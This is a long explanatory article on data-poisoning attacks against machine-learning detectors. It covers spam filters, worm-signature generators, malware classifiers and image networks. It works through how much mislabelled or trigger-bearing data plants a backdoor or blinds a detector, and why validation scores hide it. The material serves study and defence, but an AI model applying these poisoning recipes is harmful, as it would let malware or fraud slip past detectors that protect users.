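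Two years before the SpamBayes paper, Graham-Cumming described similar tests by Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), who added common English words to the spam used to train a naive Bayes filter. False alarms increased there too, and precision, the share of messages flagged as spam that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

To make a filter miss spam, an attacker needs poison labelled as legitimate. Nelson and colleagues assumed that victims would always label the attacker's mail as spam, but noted that poison with the legitimate label could be more powerful and put spam in the inbox. A follow-up, *Misleading Learners*, includes an attack that does this. Spammers who reported their own messages to Gmail as "not spam" were aiming for the same result.

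### Worm signatures

A learner that counts examples lowers a feature's weight gradually as contrary labels accumulate. A stricter kind of learner either keeps a feature or drops it entirely, and a single contrary example can be enough to make it drop the feature.

Polygraph, the target of both 2006 attacks on worm-signature generation, included a learner of this kind. A worm spreads by itself over a network and can scramble most of its content from one copy to the next, but a few bytes must stay the same for the break-in to work. Polygraph looked for those bytes by comparing a pool of suspicious traffic with a pool of innocuous traffic. Its simplest signature, a conjunction, listed all the byte strings that occurred in every suspicious sample, and traffic matched only if it contained all of them.

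A conjunction signature lists the strings that occur in every sample of the suspicious pool, and it can fail in two ways. If one sample isn't a worm and lacks the true marker, the marker drops out of the list. If every sample happens to contain some irrelevant string, that string goes into the list, and the signature then misses any worm without it.

In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song, who had also built Polygraph, exploited the second weakness. All their samples were real worms with correct labels. In one version of the attack, the worm initially carries 400 irrelevant strings and then omits one each time the defenders publish a new signature. Every signature still contains the true markers, but it also requires a string that the next copies of the worm don't have.

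The simulated outbreak had a million vulnerable machines and 1,000 monitored addresses, and a new signature reached everyone instantly. Without the attack, Polygraph needed five samples and stopped the worm after 4,990 infections. With the attack, the worm infected 330,000 machines. In a simpler version of the attack, where each copy of the worm carries a random selection of the strings, it infected 305,000.

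The same trick fails against Polygraph's Bayes signatures, which add up a weight for each string, as naive Bayes does. An irrelevant string can raise a worm's score, but leaving it out doesn't bring the score below the threshold, which Polygraph sets from normal traffic. Newsome and colleagues overcame this by using strings that occur together in a small share of normal traffic. Each worm carries only some of them, so normal messages with the full set score higher than the worm. The defenders then have to block those messages or miss every worm.

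They also discuss the closest counterpart to the attack on P, in which worm samples get into the innocuous pool. Any signature that matched the worm would then match "innocuous" traffic too, and Polygraph might fail to find a usable signature. To prevent this, Polygraph used innocuous traffic recorded before anyone knew of the vulnerability, since an attacker can't plant the true marker before knowing what it is. When P belongs to a new kind of attack, an anti-malware company could likewise take its benign examples from before P appeared, though the collection would lack newer software. This defence wouldn't stop an attacker who plants irrelevant strings in advance and uses them in a later worm.

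In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues used mislabelled samples. Each copy of their worm sent a decoy alongside it, a harmless message that resembled that copy but lacked the true markers. Systems that judge traffic by its source or statistics would put both in the suspicious pool. The signature generator Polygraph guarded against stray samples by grouping similar ones and writing a signature for each group. But each copy had more in common with its own decoy than with other copies, so Polygraph tended to group the two together and write a signature from what they shared.

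Polygraph's designers reported that it could tolerate a suspicious pool with 80% ordinary noise. Perdisci and colleagues found that 50% could defeat it if the noise was deliberate. They defeated all three of Polygraph's signature types at once in 44% of 45 trials with one decoy per worm, and in 62% with two. In 20 trials with a different choice of planted strings, the rates were 20% and 85%. They had to rebuild Polygraph from its published description because the software wasn't available.

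The attack on the Bayes signatures barely reduced the weight of the true marker. In a test with two decoys per worm, the marker occurred in only a third of the suspicious samples but still had a log weight of 8.47. Without the decoys it would have been about 9.6. The harm came from overlapping fragments of strings such as a browser's name. Polygraph treated each fragment as independent evidence, so normal messages containing the full string were given the weight of every fragment. In a test with one decoy per worm, a threshold low enough to catch the worms also flagged 11.74% of innocuous traffic, and any higher threshold missed every worm.

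Both studies concern pools that an attacker can fill with a few dozen messages, so their shares of poison are a poor guide to a training set of 100,000 records. The studies do show that a detector can fail even when a true marker keeps its weight, if the attacker changes what surrounds the marker. Decoys also depend on careless initial labelling. Newsome and colleagues observe that a system would keep decoys out of the suspicious pool if it ran each sample and checked whether the sample compromised the software.

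### Feature selection

Many detectors discard most of their features during training to save computation and avoid fitting chance patterns, so a feature that loses enough weight can be dropped from the model.

LASSO, a common method, penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. In logistic regression with this penalty, P gets a nonzero weight only if the records containing it include a large enough surplus of malicious ones over what a model without P would predict. On clean data, that model would predict 21 malicious records among the 210 that contain P, but there are 200, a surplus of 179. After the attack, it would predict 120 among 1,210, so the surplus falls to 80. With any penalty between 80 and 179 per unit of weight, the attack therefore changes P's weight from nonzero to zero.

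Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, tested LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net on malware in PDF files. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, which shrinks them without setting them to zero, and the elastic net combines the LASSO and ridge penalties. The features were the counts of 114 keywords that describe a file's structure. Each training set contained 300 files, and the attacker could add up to 75 more, or 20% of the final set. The labels of the added files were fixed in advance, and an algorithm adjusted their keyword counts step by step in whatever direction most increased the model's error.

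At 20% poison, LASSO's error rose from 2% to 20%, and the error of the other two methods rose slightly less. Copies of random training files with flipped labels did much less damage. The attack needed far less poison to disrupt the choice of features. Xiao and colleagues compared the 30 highest-weighted keywords before and after the attack, scoring identical sets as 1 and the overlap expected by chance, about eight keywords, as 0. With less than 5% poison, or about 15 files, LASSO's choice was almost random.

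Ridge regression held up best. Xiao and colleagues suggest that it spreads weight more evenly over more features, which limits what one training file can change. LASSO is known for robustness to random variation in the data, but poison pushes the data consistently in one direction, and a model that relies on few features has less to counteract it. This fits the malware example, where a detector with several independent signs of malice can still work without P. The experiment is weaker evidence about P, since the attacker aimed to cause as many errors as possible, not to remove a particular keyword, and the training sets were very small.

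The attack worked about as well when the attacker had only a separate sample of similar files instead of the real training set. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that access to the training set can matter in other cases. It constructs a LASSO problem with an "unstable" feature, which a few poisoned examples can cause LASSO to select. An attacker who sees the training data can find that feature, but one who doesn't will very probably fail. The proof doesn't show that such problems are common, and keeping the training set secret seems to have offered little protection in the PDF malware case.

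### The break-even number

For a program with P and no other telling feature, the odds that it is malicious are the ratio of malicious records with P to benign-labelled records with P. The clean data has 200 malicious records with P and 10 benign ones, so adding 190 benign-labelled records with P, or 0.19% of the training set, makes the odds even. With 191, a detector with a 50% threshold classifies the program as benign. The 1,000 records in the example are over five times as many as the attacker needs.

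Real detectors often use other thresholds. The table gives the smallest number of contrary records that brings the program's score below each one, assuming naive Bayes or logistic regression without a penalty.

| Alarm threshold | Records to add | Poisoned share | Or existing records to relabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13 | 0.013% | 12 |
| 50% | 191 | 0.19% | 96 |
| 10% | 1,791 | 1.8% | 180 |

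A company that blocks programs only when its detector is nearly certain, to spare customers false alarms, therefore makes the attacker's task easiest. To make P useless as evidence, the attacker must add 1,827 records, at which point P is equally frequent in both classes and its log weight is zero.

Below these numbers, the attack weakens P without changing the verdict. With 50 added records, P's log weight falls from 5.19 to 3.40, but the probability of malice is still 77%. The earliest records reduce the weight most. The first ten double the benign count and halve the likelihood ratio, while the last ten of the 1,000 lower the ratio by about 1%.

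Common patterns are much harder to weaken. If P occurred in 5,000 malicious records and 250 benign ones, it would indicate malice just as reliably, at 95.2%, but the break-even number would be 4,750, or 4.5% of the training set. The attacker has to add enough mislabelled examples to offset the true examples of the pattern, however large the rest of the data is. If a developer collects ten times as many records and P is equally frequent among them, the break-even number rises tenfold but the required share stays the same.

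Redundant evidence raises the number of contrary records required even faster. In naive Bayes, each further sign of malice in a program multiplies that number by at least the sign's likelihood ratio. One feature like Q, with a ratio of 10, raises the break-even number from 190 to about 2,000. Two raise it to about 45,000, nearly a third of the training set, because each added file without these features makes them rarer among benign records and so more telling. This holds only if the attacker's files lack those features, and files copied from the same malware would usually have them.

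## How neural networks learn a planted exception

When some training labels contradict the rest, a detector whose only feature is P can only fit a compromise between them. A large neural network can often fit both by keeping its general rule about P and storing the attacker's files as an exception.

Suppose again that all 1,000 of the attacker's files share a marker, R, that no other program has. A rule that ignores R has a total loss of at least about 540 on the 1,210 records with P. The rule "P means malicious, unless R is present" has a total loss of about 40, the same as before the attack, so training favours the exception.

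Logistic regression can learn this rule only if its developers listed R as a feature. A neural network can learn a marker that nobody listed, or link the exception to an unusual combination of common features.

The attacker's files can therefore discredit P itself only if they have nothing in common that sets them apart from real malware. But the marked files have given the attacker a backdoor, because adding R to a malicious program with P now gets it past the detector.

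### Memorisation capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) works out when a family of classifiers can fit such an exception. It starts from a true classifier that labels all real data correctly. The family can memorise k irrelevant sets on top of it if there are k separate groups of inputs such that, for any choice of one label per group, some classifier in the family gives every group its chosen label and still agrees with the true classifier on real data with probability 1. The memorisation capacity is the largest such k.

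A simple detector might score a program by adding 5 if it contains P, subtracting 10 if it contains R, and always subtracting 2.5, then label it malicious if the total is positive. A program with P alone scores 2.5, one with neither scores −2.5, and one with both scores −7.5. No real program contains R, so changing R's weight doesn't affect any verdict on real data. The attacker can therefore choose the label for programs that contain both features, which means the capacity is at least 1. More generally, if each input is a list of d numbers but the real data vary in only s independent directions, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least d − s.

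If the real data fill a solid convex region on both sides of a linear boundary through a fixed point, the capacity for exceptions is zero, because any shift of the boundary misclassifies some real inputs. A more flexible model can fit exceptions even when the real data fill the whole region. Suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1, the true label changes s times over that interval, and the model's label can change up to d times. Each exception takes two changes, one at each end, so the model can fit at least (d − s)/2 exceptions, rounded down. Each exception covers a single exact value, which random data almost never include but an attacker can choose.

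Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack is possible if the capacity is at least 1, counting only groups that the attacker can create by adding a trigger, and impossible if it is zero. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once. The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success is on the order of

(V + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family of classifiers can label in every possible way.

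The formula doesn't include the number of clean examples. Unlike P, a new trigger has no true examples for the poisoned files to outweigh, so the same number of poisoned files can work in a much larger training set.

The theorem assumes that some classifier in the family labels the real data perfectly and that training finds a rule with no errors on the training set, including the poisoned examples. Real malware data only approximately meet these assumptions, because a few benign programs also contain P. The formula is also a poor guide to how much poison a network needs, because V can run into the millions for a large network, while real attacks have succeeded with a few dozen examples. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) extends the theory to a single poisoned example.

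### Why the trigger outweighs the evidence

A trigger is usually a simple pattern that looks the same in every poisoned example, and those examples all have the attacker's label. Genuine evidence for a label is less consistent. Malicious programs, for example, differ from one another and share some features with benign ones.

At the start of training, a logistic regression model gives every record a 50% probability of being malicious. The 1,000 poisoned files then pull R's weight towards "benign" with a combined pull of 500, and no record pulls it the other way. They also pull P's weight down. But as R's weight grows, the model comes to fit the poisoned files through R alone, so their pull on P's weight fades and the 200 malicious records restore it.

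*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes this fading as a general effect. Once one feature has raised the probability of the labelled class to 99%, the factor that scales the record's gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.01, so training barely develops the other features.

In a demonstration from *Gradient Starvation*, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate them, the network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. After the points were shifted slightly, the horizontal coordinate alone could separate the classes by a narrow margin, and the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training, several common forms of regularisation and a different architecture made no difference. The paper also includes a proof for two interacting features that strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response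 to the weaker. The proof assumes a very wide network, which behaves almost like a linear model.

Its introduction compares such networks to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic in 1904 but was responding to its trainer's unconscious movements. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means relying on a superficial feature that happens to fit the training labels.

Networks also tend to prefer simple features to complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this on artificial data in which one simple feature and several complex ones all predicted the label. The networks did no better than chance when the simple feature was scrambled, but they still ranked the two classes perfectly when all the complex features were scrambled instead. Increasing the number of complex features didn't reduce this reliance on the simple one. The triggers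 planted in poisoned data, such as a small patch or a fixed string of bytes, are also very simple features.

The evidence for such an extreme preference comes mostly from constructed data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this to the lack of a general definition of a "feature", and give a definition and proofs for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites work on natural images in which filtering the training images to change only their surface statistics badly reduced a network's test performance.

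In these experiments, the simple feature fitted every example, so the network could classify them all without learning the other features. In a backdoor attack, the trigger fits only the poisoned examples, so the network must also learn the genuine evidence to classify the rest. The poison also teaches the network to follow the trigger when the two conflict, because every poisoned file contains both the trigger and genuine signs of malice but is labelled "benign".

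### Attacks on face and image recognition

Early attacks on neural networks needed very few examples. In 2017, Chen, Liu and colleagues attacked face-recognition systems trained on about 600,000 images (*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*). Their attacker knew neither the model nor the training data. Five poisoned images were enough to make a system accept variations of one chosen picture as a particular person. About 50, or 0.008% of the training set, planted a backdoor triggered by a chosen pattern in any image, with a success rate above 90%. In one demonstration, the trigger was a physical pair of reading glasses. The system recognised anyone wearing them as the target person, while a different pair had no effect.

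Chen and colleagues put the trigger in the training images, but an attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing only the labels. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) studied this attack, which a group of dishonest annotators could carry out, in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*. They trained a model with an ordinary backdoor, then searched for wrong labels on clean images that would push another model's parameters in the same direction.

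Changing 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10 (1,000 of 50,000) gave an attack success rate of 99.4% on pictures of trucks overlaid with a faint wave pattern. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. Two simpler ways of choosing the labels required changing about ten times as many. Choosing the images that most resembled the trigger pixel by pixel worked little better than choosing them at random, so the network must learn the association in a less obvious way.

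The 99.4% figure is close to the best case. With the same number of wrong labels, the attack succeeded 81% of the time on a second type of network and 48% on a third. When the trigger was a change to three pixels, it succeeded only 21% of the time on the first network. Each of these attacks was also designed for the network it was tested on, although an attack using 1,500 labels designed for one network still succeeded 98% of the time on another.

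### Clean-label attacks

Wrong labels help the attacker because the ordinary features of a picture don't predict them. If a picture of a truck carries the label "deer", the network's loss on it stays high until the network learns to use the trigger or memorises the picture. If the picture shows a deer, the network can fit the label using the deer's ordinary features, so learning the trigger would reduce the loss only a little.

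Rarity also makes the trigger harder to learn. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features within a class slow down the learning of rare ones. In a clean-label attack, the trigger is a rare feature of a class that the network can already recognise.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. Accuracy on clean images was 86% to 87% throughout. The table gives accuracy on images with the trigger added, so lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

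| Labels of the poisoned images | Poisoned share | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (two versions) | 1.5% | 20% and 50% |
| Wrong (two versions) | 5% | 13% and 11% |
| Correct, with natural features weakened | 1.5% | 76% |
| Correct, with natural features weakened | 5% | 42% |
| Correct, with natural features intact | 5% | 72% |
| Correct, with natural features intact | 10% | 52% |

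An attacker can weaken the natural features of the poisoned images by altering them so that their true class is harder to recognise. The network then learns to rely more on the trigger, which makes the attack considerably more effective.

Poisoning a malware detector also takes a relatively large share of the training files when those files keep their correct labels. In *Being Single Has Benefits*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) added three harmless sections to correctly labelled benign files in EMBER, a public data set with 600,000 labelled training files. They later added the same sections to one malicious program. To reduce a neural network's detection rate for that program to 50%, they had to poison an average of 3.7% of the training files. Reducing it to zero took 7.5%, or about 45,000 files. For LightGBM, a detector built from decision trees, the shares were 4.1% and 8.7%.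 To explain these shares, they point to the correct labels and to the small number of features that an attacker can change without breaking a program.

Even at those shares, overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on either detector. The same researchers also tried to hide whole malware families without a trigger, by making benign files resemble the family. With 1% poison, LightGBM's average detection rate for a targeted family fell from 95% to 47%. But the attack also made the detectors misclassify other files, and with 8% poison their overall accuracy fell to 88% and 89%. The trigger attack did less damage because it taught the detectors an exception that didn't apply to other programs. The comparison slightly favours the trigger attack, since it hid one program at a time and the family attack had to hide many.

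An attacker can change the verdict on one particular input without using a trigger. According to the project page for *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, one innocent-looking image is sometimes enough. Shapira and colleagues explain that this works when a developer retrains an already trained network for a new task. The attacker makes an image that looks like one class but has a representation (the network's internal description of the image) close to that of the target input. Training a network from scratch also changes the representations, and the attack then needs more images.

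### How the exception forms during training

Two papers from 2026 examine how training turns poisoned examples into a response to the trigger. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) compare a linear model with one that has a single extra unit. The unit measures how far an input lies along a chosen direction and squares the result:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

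Here u is the direction and β is the weight on the squared term. On clean data β is zero, so the unit has no effect. Poisoned examples make β negative, and because of the square, an input with a strong trigger gets a large push towards the attacker's class.

With the squared term, an attacker who has few poisoned examples can use a much weaker trigger. If the number of poisoned examples falls to a hundredth, the trigger must be ten times as strong for the linear model, but only about three times as strong for the model with the extra unit. The effect on clean accuracy is proportional to the square of the poisoned share, so it is tiny for small attacks. On data simulated from the statistics of handwritten threes and eights, with 1% of one class poisoned, the attack success rate was 97% with the unit and 15% without it.

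The analysis assumes that the unit already points towards the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik also trained the unit's direction, it reached 60% to 95% of the best possible alignment, so the assumption is only moderately optimistic for the attacker. They also found that ordinary networks needed a weaker trigger when training could change their internal features than when those features were fixed.

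Clean data can also help a network learn the trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) started with a small network that could already read handwritten digits. They trained it further on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The training set also included 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. Afterwards the network read almost every patched 0 to 4 as a 7, but it did so for only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s.

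They then added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch and repeated the training. This cut the poisoned share from 20% to 4.3%, yet the network now classified 60.5% of the patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. It almost never made that mistake on images without the patch. When they instead added 9,000 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the rate fell to 6.2%.

In the first training set, the shapes 0 to 4 and the patch always appeared together, so either could account for the label 7. The clean images of 0 to 4 ruled out the shapes and left only the patch. Clarke and colleagues capture this in a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

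L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the penalty on the weights for the ordinary features and the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated clean examples (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

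The researchers call the model a simplified hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why enough poison can sometimes work alone, as it did in some of their experiments with language models. But the principle applies directly to the malware detector, where the 200 malicious records that contain P but not R are the contrasting examples. By training on them, the network learns to connect the label "benign" with R instead of P. If a developer suspects an attack and collects more real malware with P, the new examples would keep the network from treating P as a sign of benign software, but could also tie the backdoor more closely to R.

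*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) tracked six backdoor attacks during training using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. At certain phases, the poisoned data behaved differently from the clean classes, and the pattern varied by attack. The loss on poisoned examples also often falls early in training, which some detection methods exploit.

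### Triggers and natural features

A network learns a trigger the way it learns any other useful feature, so it is hard to define what a defender should look for. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature.

In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels alone. A network trained on the result tended to classify any picture with an added hat as a cat. The training pictures were plausible and their labels were correct, and an honest collection could happen to contain many cats in hats. Some backdoors arise without an attacker, as when adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else makes a network trained on the original ImageNet classify it as "tennis ball".

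Every defence therefore depends on some assumption, such as that poisoned examples have unusual representations, that the trigger is small, or that the poison doesn't help the network with clean examples. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. The hat is a large trigger, for instance, and correctly labelled poison may well help with clean examples.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To measure a feature's strength, they consider models trained on random parts of the data. Let g(k) be the average margin by which these models favour the given label on examples with the feature, when k other such examples are in the training data. The strength at k is

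s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example with the feature helps. The assumption is that the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature found in the same number of examples. If an attack works, g must rise from a low value without poison to a high one with it, so the strength must be large somewhere in between. And if some natural feature were stronger still, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's own trigger.

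They tested this on the eight attacks in the table, training 100,000 models for each. In seven cases, the estimated strength separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly. The exception was an attack with wrong labels and 5% poison. Each model trained on a random half of the data, and half of the poison was enough for the backdoor to work fully, so more poisoned examples had no effect and their measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead solved the problem. A defender would have to notice that half of the data was too much without knowing how much poison there was.

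The assumption fits an attack with a marker like R better than one that discredits P. All the records with R have the same label, so each one makes the network more confident about the others. Records with P have conflicting labels, so adding one labelled benign makes the network more confident about the attacker's files but less confident about real malware. These effects partly cancel, so P is unlikely to stand out as the strongest feature.

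## Why validation scores barely move

Before releasing a retrained malware detector, a developer checks it on a validation set. This check can miss an attack for three reasons. The validation data may come from the same poisoned source as the training data, so its labels match the model's mistakes. It may be clean but contain so few programs with pattern P that missing them all hardly changes the average score. Or, if the attacker planted a backdoor, the validation data may not contain the trigger.

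Suppose an uncorrupted detector flags every program containing P, a corrupted one passes all of them, and the two agree on every other program. The developer has 20,000 clean validation records in the same proportions as the original training data. Of these, 2,000 are malicious, and P occurs in 40 of the malicious records and two of the benign ones. The table also includes a detector with a backdoor triggered by R, the marker that occurs only in the attacker's files.

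| Validation data | Attack | Sound detector's errors on records with P | Attacked detector's errors on them | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,200 records from the poisoned source | P discredited | 202 | 40 | +0.80 points |
| 20,000 clean records | P discredited | 2 | 40 | −0.19 points |
| 20,000 clean records | Backdoor triggered by R | 2 | 2 | 0 |

### Validation data from the poisoned source

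Developers often split one collection at random into training and validation data. Suppose the attacker contributed 1,200 of a collection's 121,200 records, and the developer sets aside a sixth for validation. About 1,000 of the attacker's records then go into training and 200 into validation. The validation set now has 242 records with P, 40 labelled malicious and 202 benign.

The sound detector flags all 242 files, and 202 of those results count as errors under the labels. The corrupted detector passes all 242, and only 40 of those results count as errors. Its measured accuracy is therefore higher by 162/20,200, or 0.80 percentage points. Its recall, the share of malware caught, is still two points lower, but fewer apparent false alarms make up for that. If both detectors catch 90% of the other malware and wrongly flag 1% of the other benign files, the sound one has an F1 score of 86.2%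 and the corrupted one 89.5%.

A developer who selects models by accuracy or F1 will therefore choose the corrupted model. They might also test a method that removes poison from the training data, see the score drop, and abandon the method. More validation data from the same source makes this worse, because the gap stays at 0.80 points while the margin of error shrinks.

Ordinary labelling mistakes can mislead model selection in a similar way. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and had five people review each one that was checked. They estimated that, on average across the test sets, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. In ImageNet's validation set, they confirmed errors in 2,916 of 50,000 labels, about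 6%, and a smaller expert review suggested the true figure was closer to 20%.

Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it almost reversed their ranking on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had learned to reproduce systematic labelling errors, which raised their scores on the original labels. Part of the reversal may come from how Northcutt and colleagues found the mislabelled images. They used a ResNet-50 to flag labels that looked wrong, which could favour models that make similar predictions. Even so, an attacker's labels are more systematic than these accidental errors, so a model gains more from learning them.

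The remedy is a trusted set, whose labels someone has checked independently of the source of the training data. The independence of the check matters more than the size of the set. If antivirus engines produced the false labels, rescanning the validation files with the same engines would probably reproduce the errors. Running the files in isolation or giving them to an analyst could correct the labels.

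A developer with little time for checking can start with the records that the new detector and an older, uncorrupted one classify differently. Suppose these are the 242 records with P and 400 correctly labelled records without it. The attacker's 200 records make up 31% of that group, compared with 1% of the whole validation set, so a developer who checks 20 of the group at random should find about six wrong labels. This works only if the older detector was trained before the attack.

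### Rare patterns in clean data

When the validation labels are correct, the corrupted detector scores only slightly lower than the sound one. It makes 38 more errors on 20,000 examples, which lowers accuracy by 0.19 percentage points. It also misses 40 more of the 2,000 positive examples, which lowers recall by two points. With trusted labels, a detector no longer gains accuracy by reproducing the attacker's labels, but the damage can still be hard to see in overall accuracy.

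A developer might dismiss such a small fall in accuracy as sampling error. For a detector that is 98% accurate, the 95% margin of error on 20,000 records is about 0.19 points either way, roughly the size of the fall. Recall is a better warning sign because its two-point fall is larger than its margin of error, which is 1.3 points at 90% recall on 2,000 malicious records.

But these margins apply to each score considered separately. If the developer ran both detectors on the same records, the two would disagree on only 42, and the sound one would be right on 40 of those. If the detectors were equally accurate, the chance of a split this uneven would be less than one in a billion. In practice, the developer has no otherwise identical sound detector to compare against, only last month's model, which differs in many other ways.

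Neural networks also vary between training runs, because they start from random parameters and see the data in a random order. Suppose two clean runs disagree on 400 of the 20,000 records, and each is equally likely to be right on any of them. The difference in their scores has a standard deviation of 20 records, or 0.1 percentage points. About 3% of the time, a clean retraining would classify at least 38 fewer records correctly than the previous run, so a company that retrains every week would see such a fall once or twice a year without any attack.

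Dahme (2026) points out in *Poisoned Acoustics* that if an attack affects only one class, overall accuracy can't fall by more than that class's share of the data. Dahme trained a network to identify vehicles from street recordings in Melbourne. Cars made up 84% of the clips and trucks 2.7%. Relabelling 48 truck clips (0.5% of the data) as cars made the network classify 95.7% of test trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

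The limit follows from arithmetic, but the experiment is weak evidence about small attacks. Each result comes from only three training runs, and the 48 relabelled clips were about 26% of the trucks in the training set. The clean network was only about three percentage points more accurate than a rule that calls every vehicle a car. In one setting, 192 truck clips were reportedly relabelled, although the training set contained only about 182. Still, separate scores for each vehicle class would have immediately exposed a failure of this size.

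Scores by class wouldn't be enough to reveal errors on programs with P, since these are only 2% of the malicious class. Medical imaging has the same problem without any attacker. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a network for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019). They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients who had a chest drain, and 0.77 for those without one.

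A network for detecting collapsed lungs had apparently learned to look for chest drains, the usual treatment, which were present in 80% of the positive cases in the test set. It was therefore worst on untreated patients, who are the ones in danger. In a separate data set, a network for hip fractures caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. The 90.0% is imprecise because it is based on only 38 cases, but the overall figure did not reveal that the network did worse on any group.

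### Attacks on subgroups

Jagielski and colleagues used this weakness to design an attack. The attacker can pick a group by known attributes, such as age and education, or let an algorithm find one. For the second approach, the attacker trains a network on a separate sample of similar data and sorts the examples into 100 clusters by their representations in the network. The attacker then chooses a cluster, copies examples from it, and gives all the copies the same wrong label.

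Their CIFAR-10 attack used 126 poisoned images, 0.5% of a training set of 25,000. They report the resulting 74% as the targeted group's error in the introduction, but as the rise in error over a clean model in the detailed results. Groups found by clustering were usually easier to attack than those defined by attributes. On US census data, 48 poisoned records raised the error on one cluster by 67 percentage points.

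The attack also slightly affected inputs outside the targeted group. For the five worst-hit CIFAR-10 groups, Jagielski and colleagues used about as many poisoned images as each group had clean ones. Error rose by an average of 62 percentage points within the targeted group and 1.3 points outside it. An average group holds 1% of the images, so that increase within the group would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.6 points. Most of the drop in overall accuracy would therefore come from errors on other images, and it would give a developer no reason to suspect that the model fails on one group. On film reviews, the side effects were smaller still, and one model became slightly more accurate outside the targeted group.

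Some learning algorithms provably can't resist this kind of data poisoning. Suppose the n training records fall into k groups that don't overlap. The algorithm gives each group the label that most of its training records have, since this causes the fewest errors. The attacker copies every record in the smallest group and reverses the labels on the copies.

The vote in that group is now tied, and nothing in the data indicates which half is genuine, so no algorithm of this kind can be relied on to keep the original answer more than half the time. The smallest group has at most n/k records, so the attacker never needs to add more than that. If the smallest group makes up a share α of the population, fewer than 2αn poisoned records are very likely to be enough. In their example, with 1,000 records, five groups and α = 1%, the general limit is 200 poisoned records, but 20 are enough with a probability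 above 99%.

A detector whose only feature is P fits this description. Adding a copy of each of the 210 records with P, with its label reversed, would leave 210 labelled malicious and 210 labelled benign. Adding 190 benign-labelled records also produces a tie, with 20 fewer added records.

The theorem covers nearest-neighbour classifiers and some linear models with more parameters than data. It applies less clearly to neural networks, because there is only partial evidence that they treat a group as a unit. In the experiments, no group's accuracy fell to zero even when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones by two to one. The proof also applies only to defences without human input. Jagielski and colleagues note that a diverse, carefully labelled validation set might reveal an attack if the developer knows which groups to include.

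To find which groups are easiest to attack, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, attacked about 15,000 groups in artificial data sets and US census data. For each group, they looked for the fewest poisoned points that made a linear support vector machine misclassify half of the group. In one data set with well-separated classes, four example groups required poison equal to between 5% and 36% of the clean data. Neither a group's size nor the clean model's accuracy on it predicted how much poison was needed.

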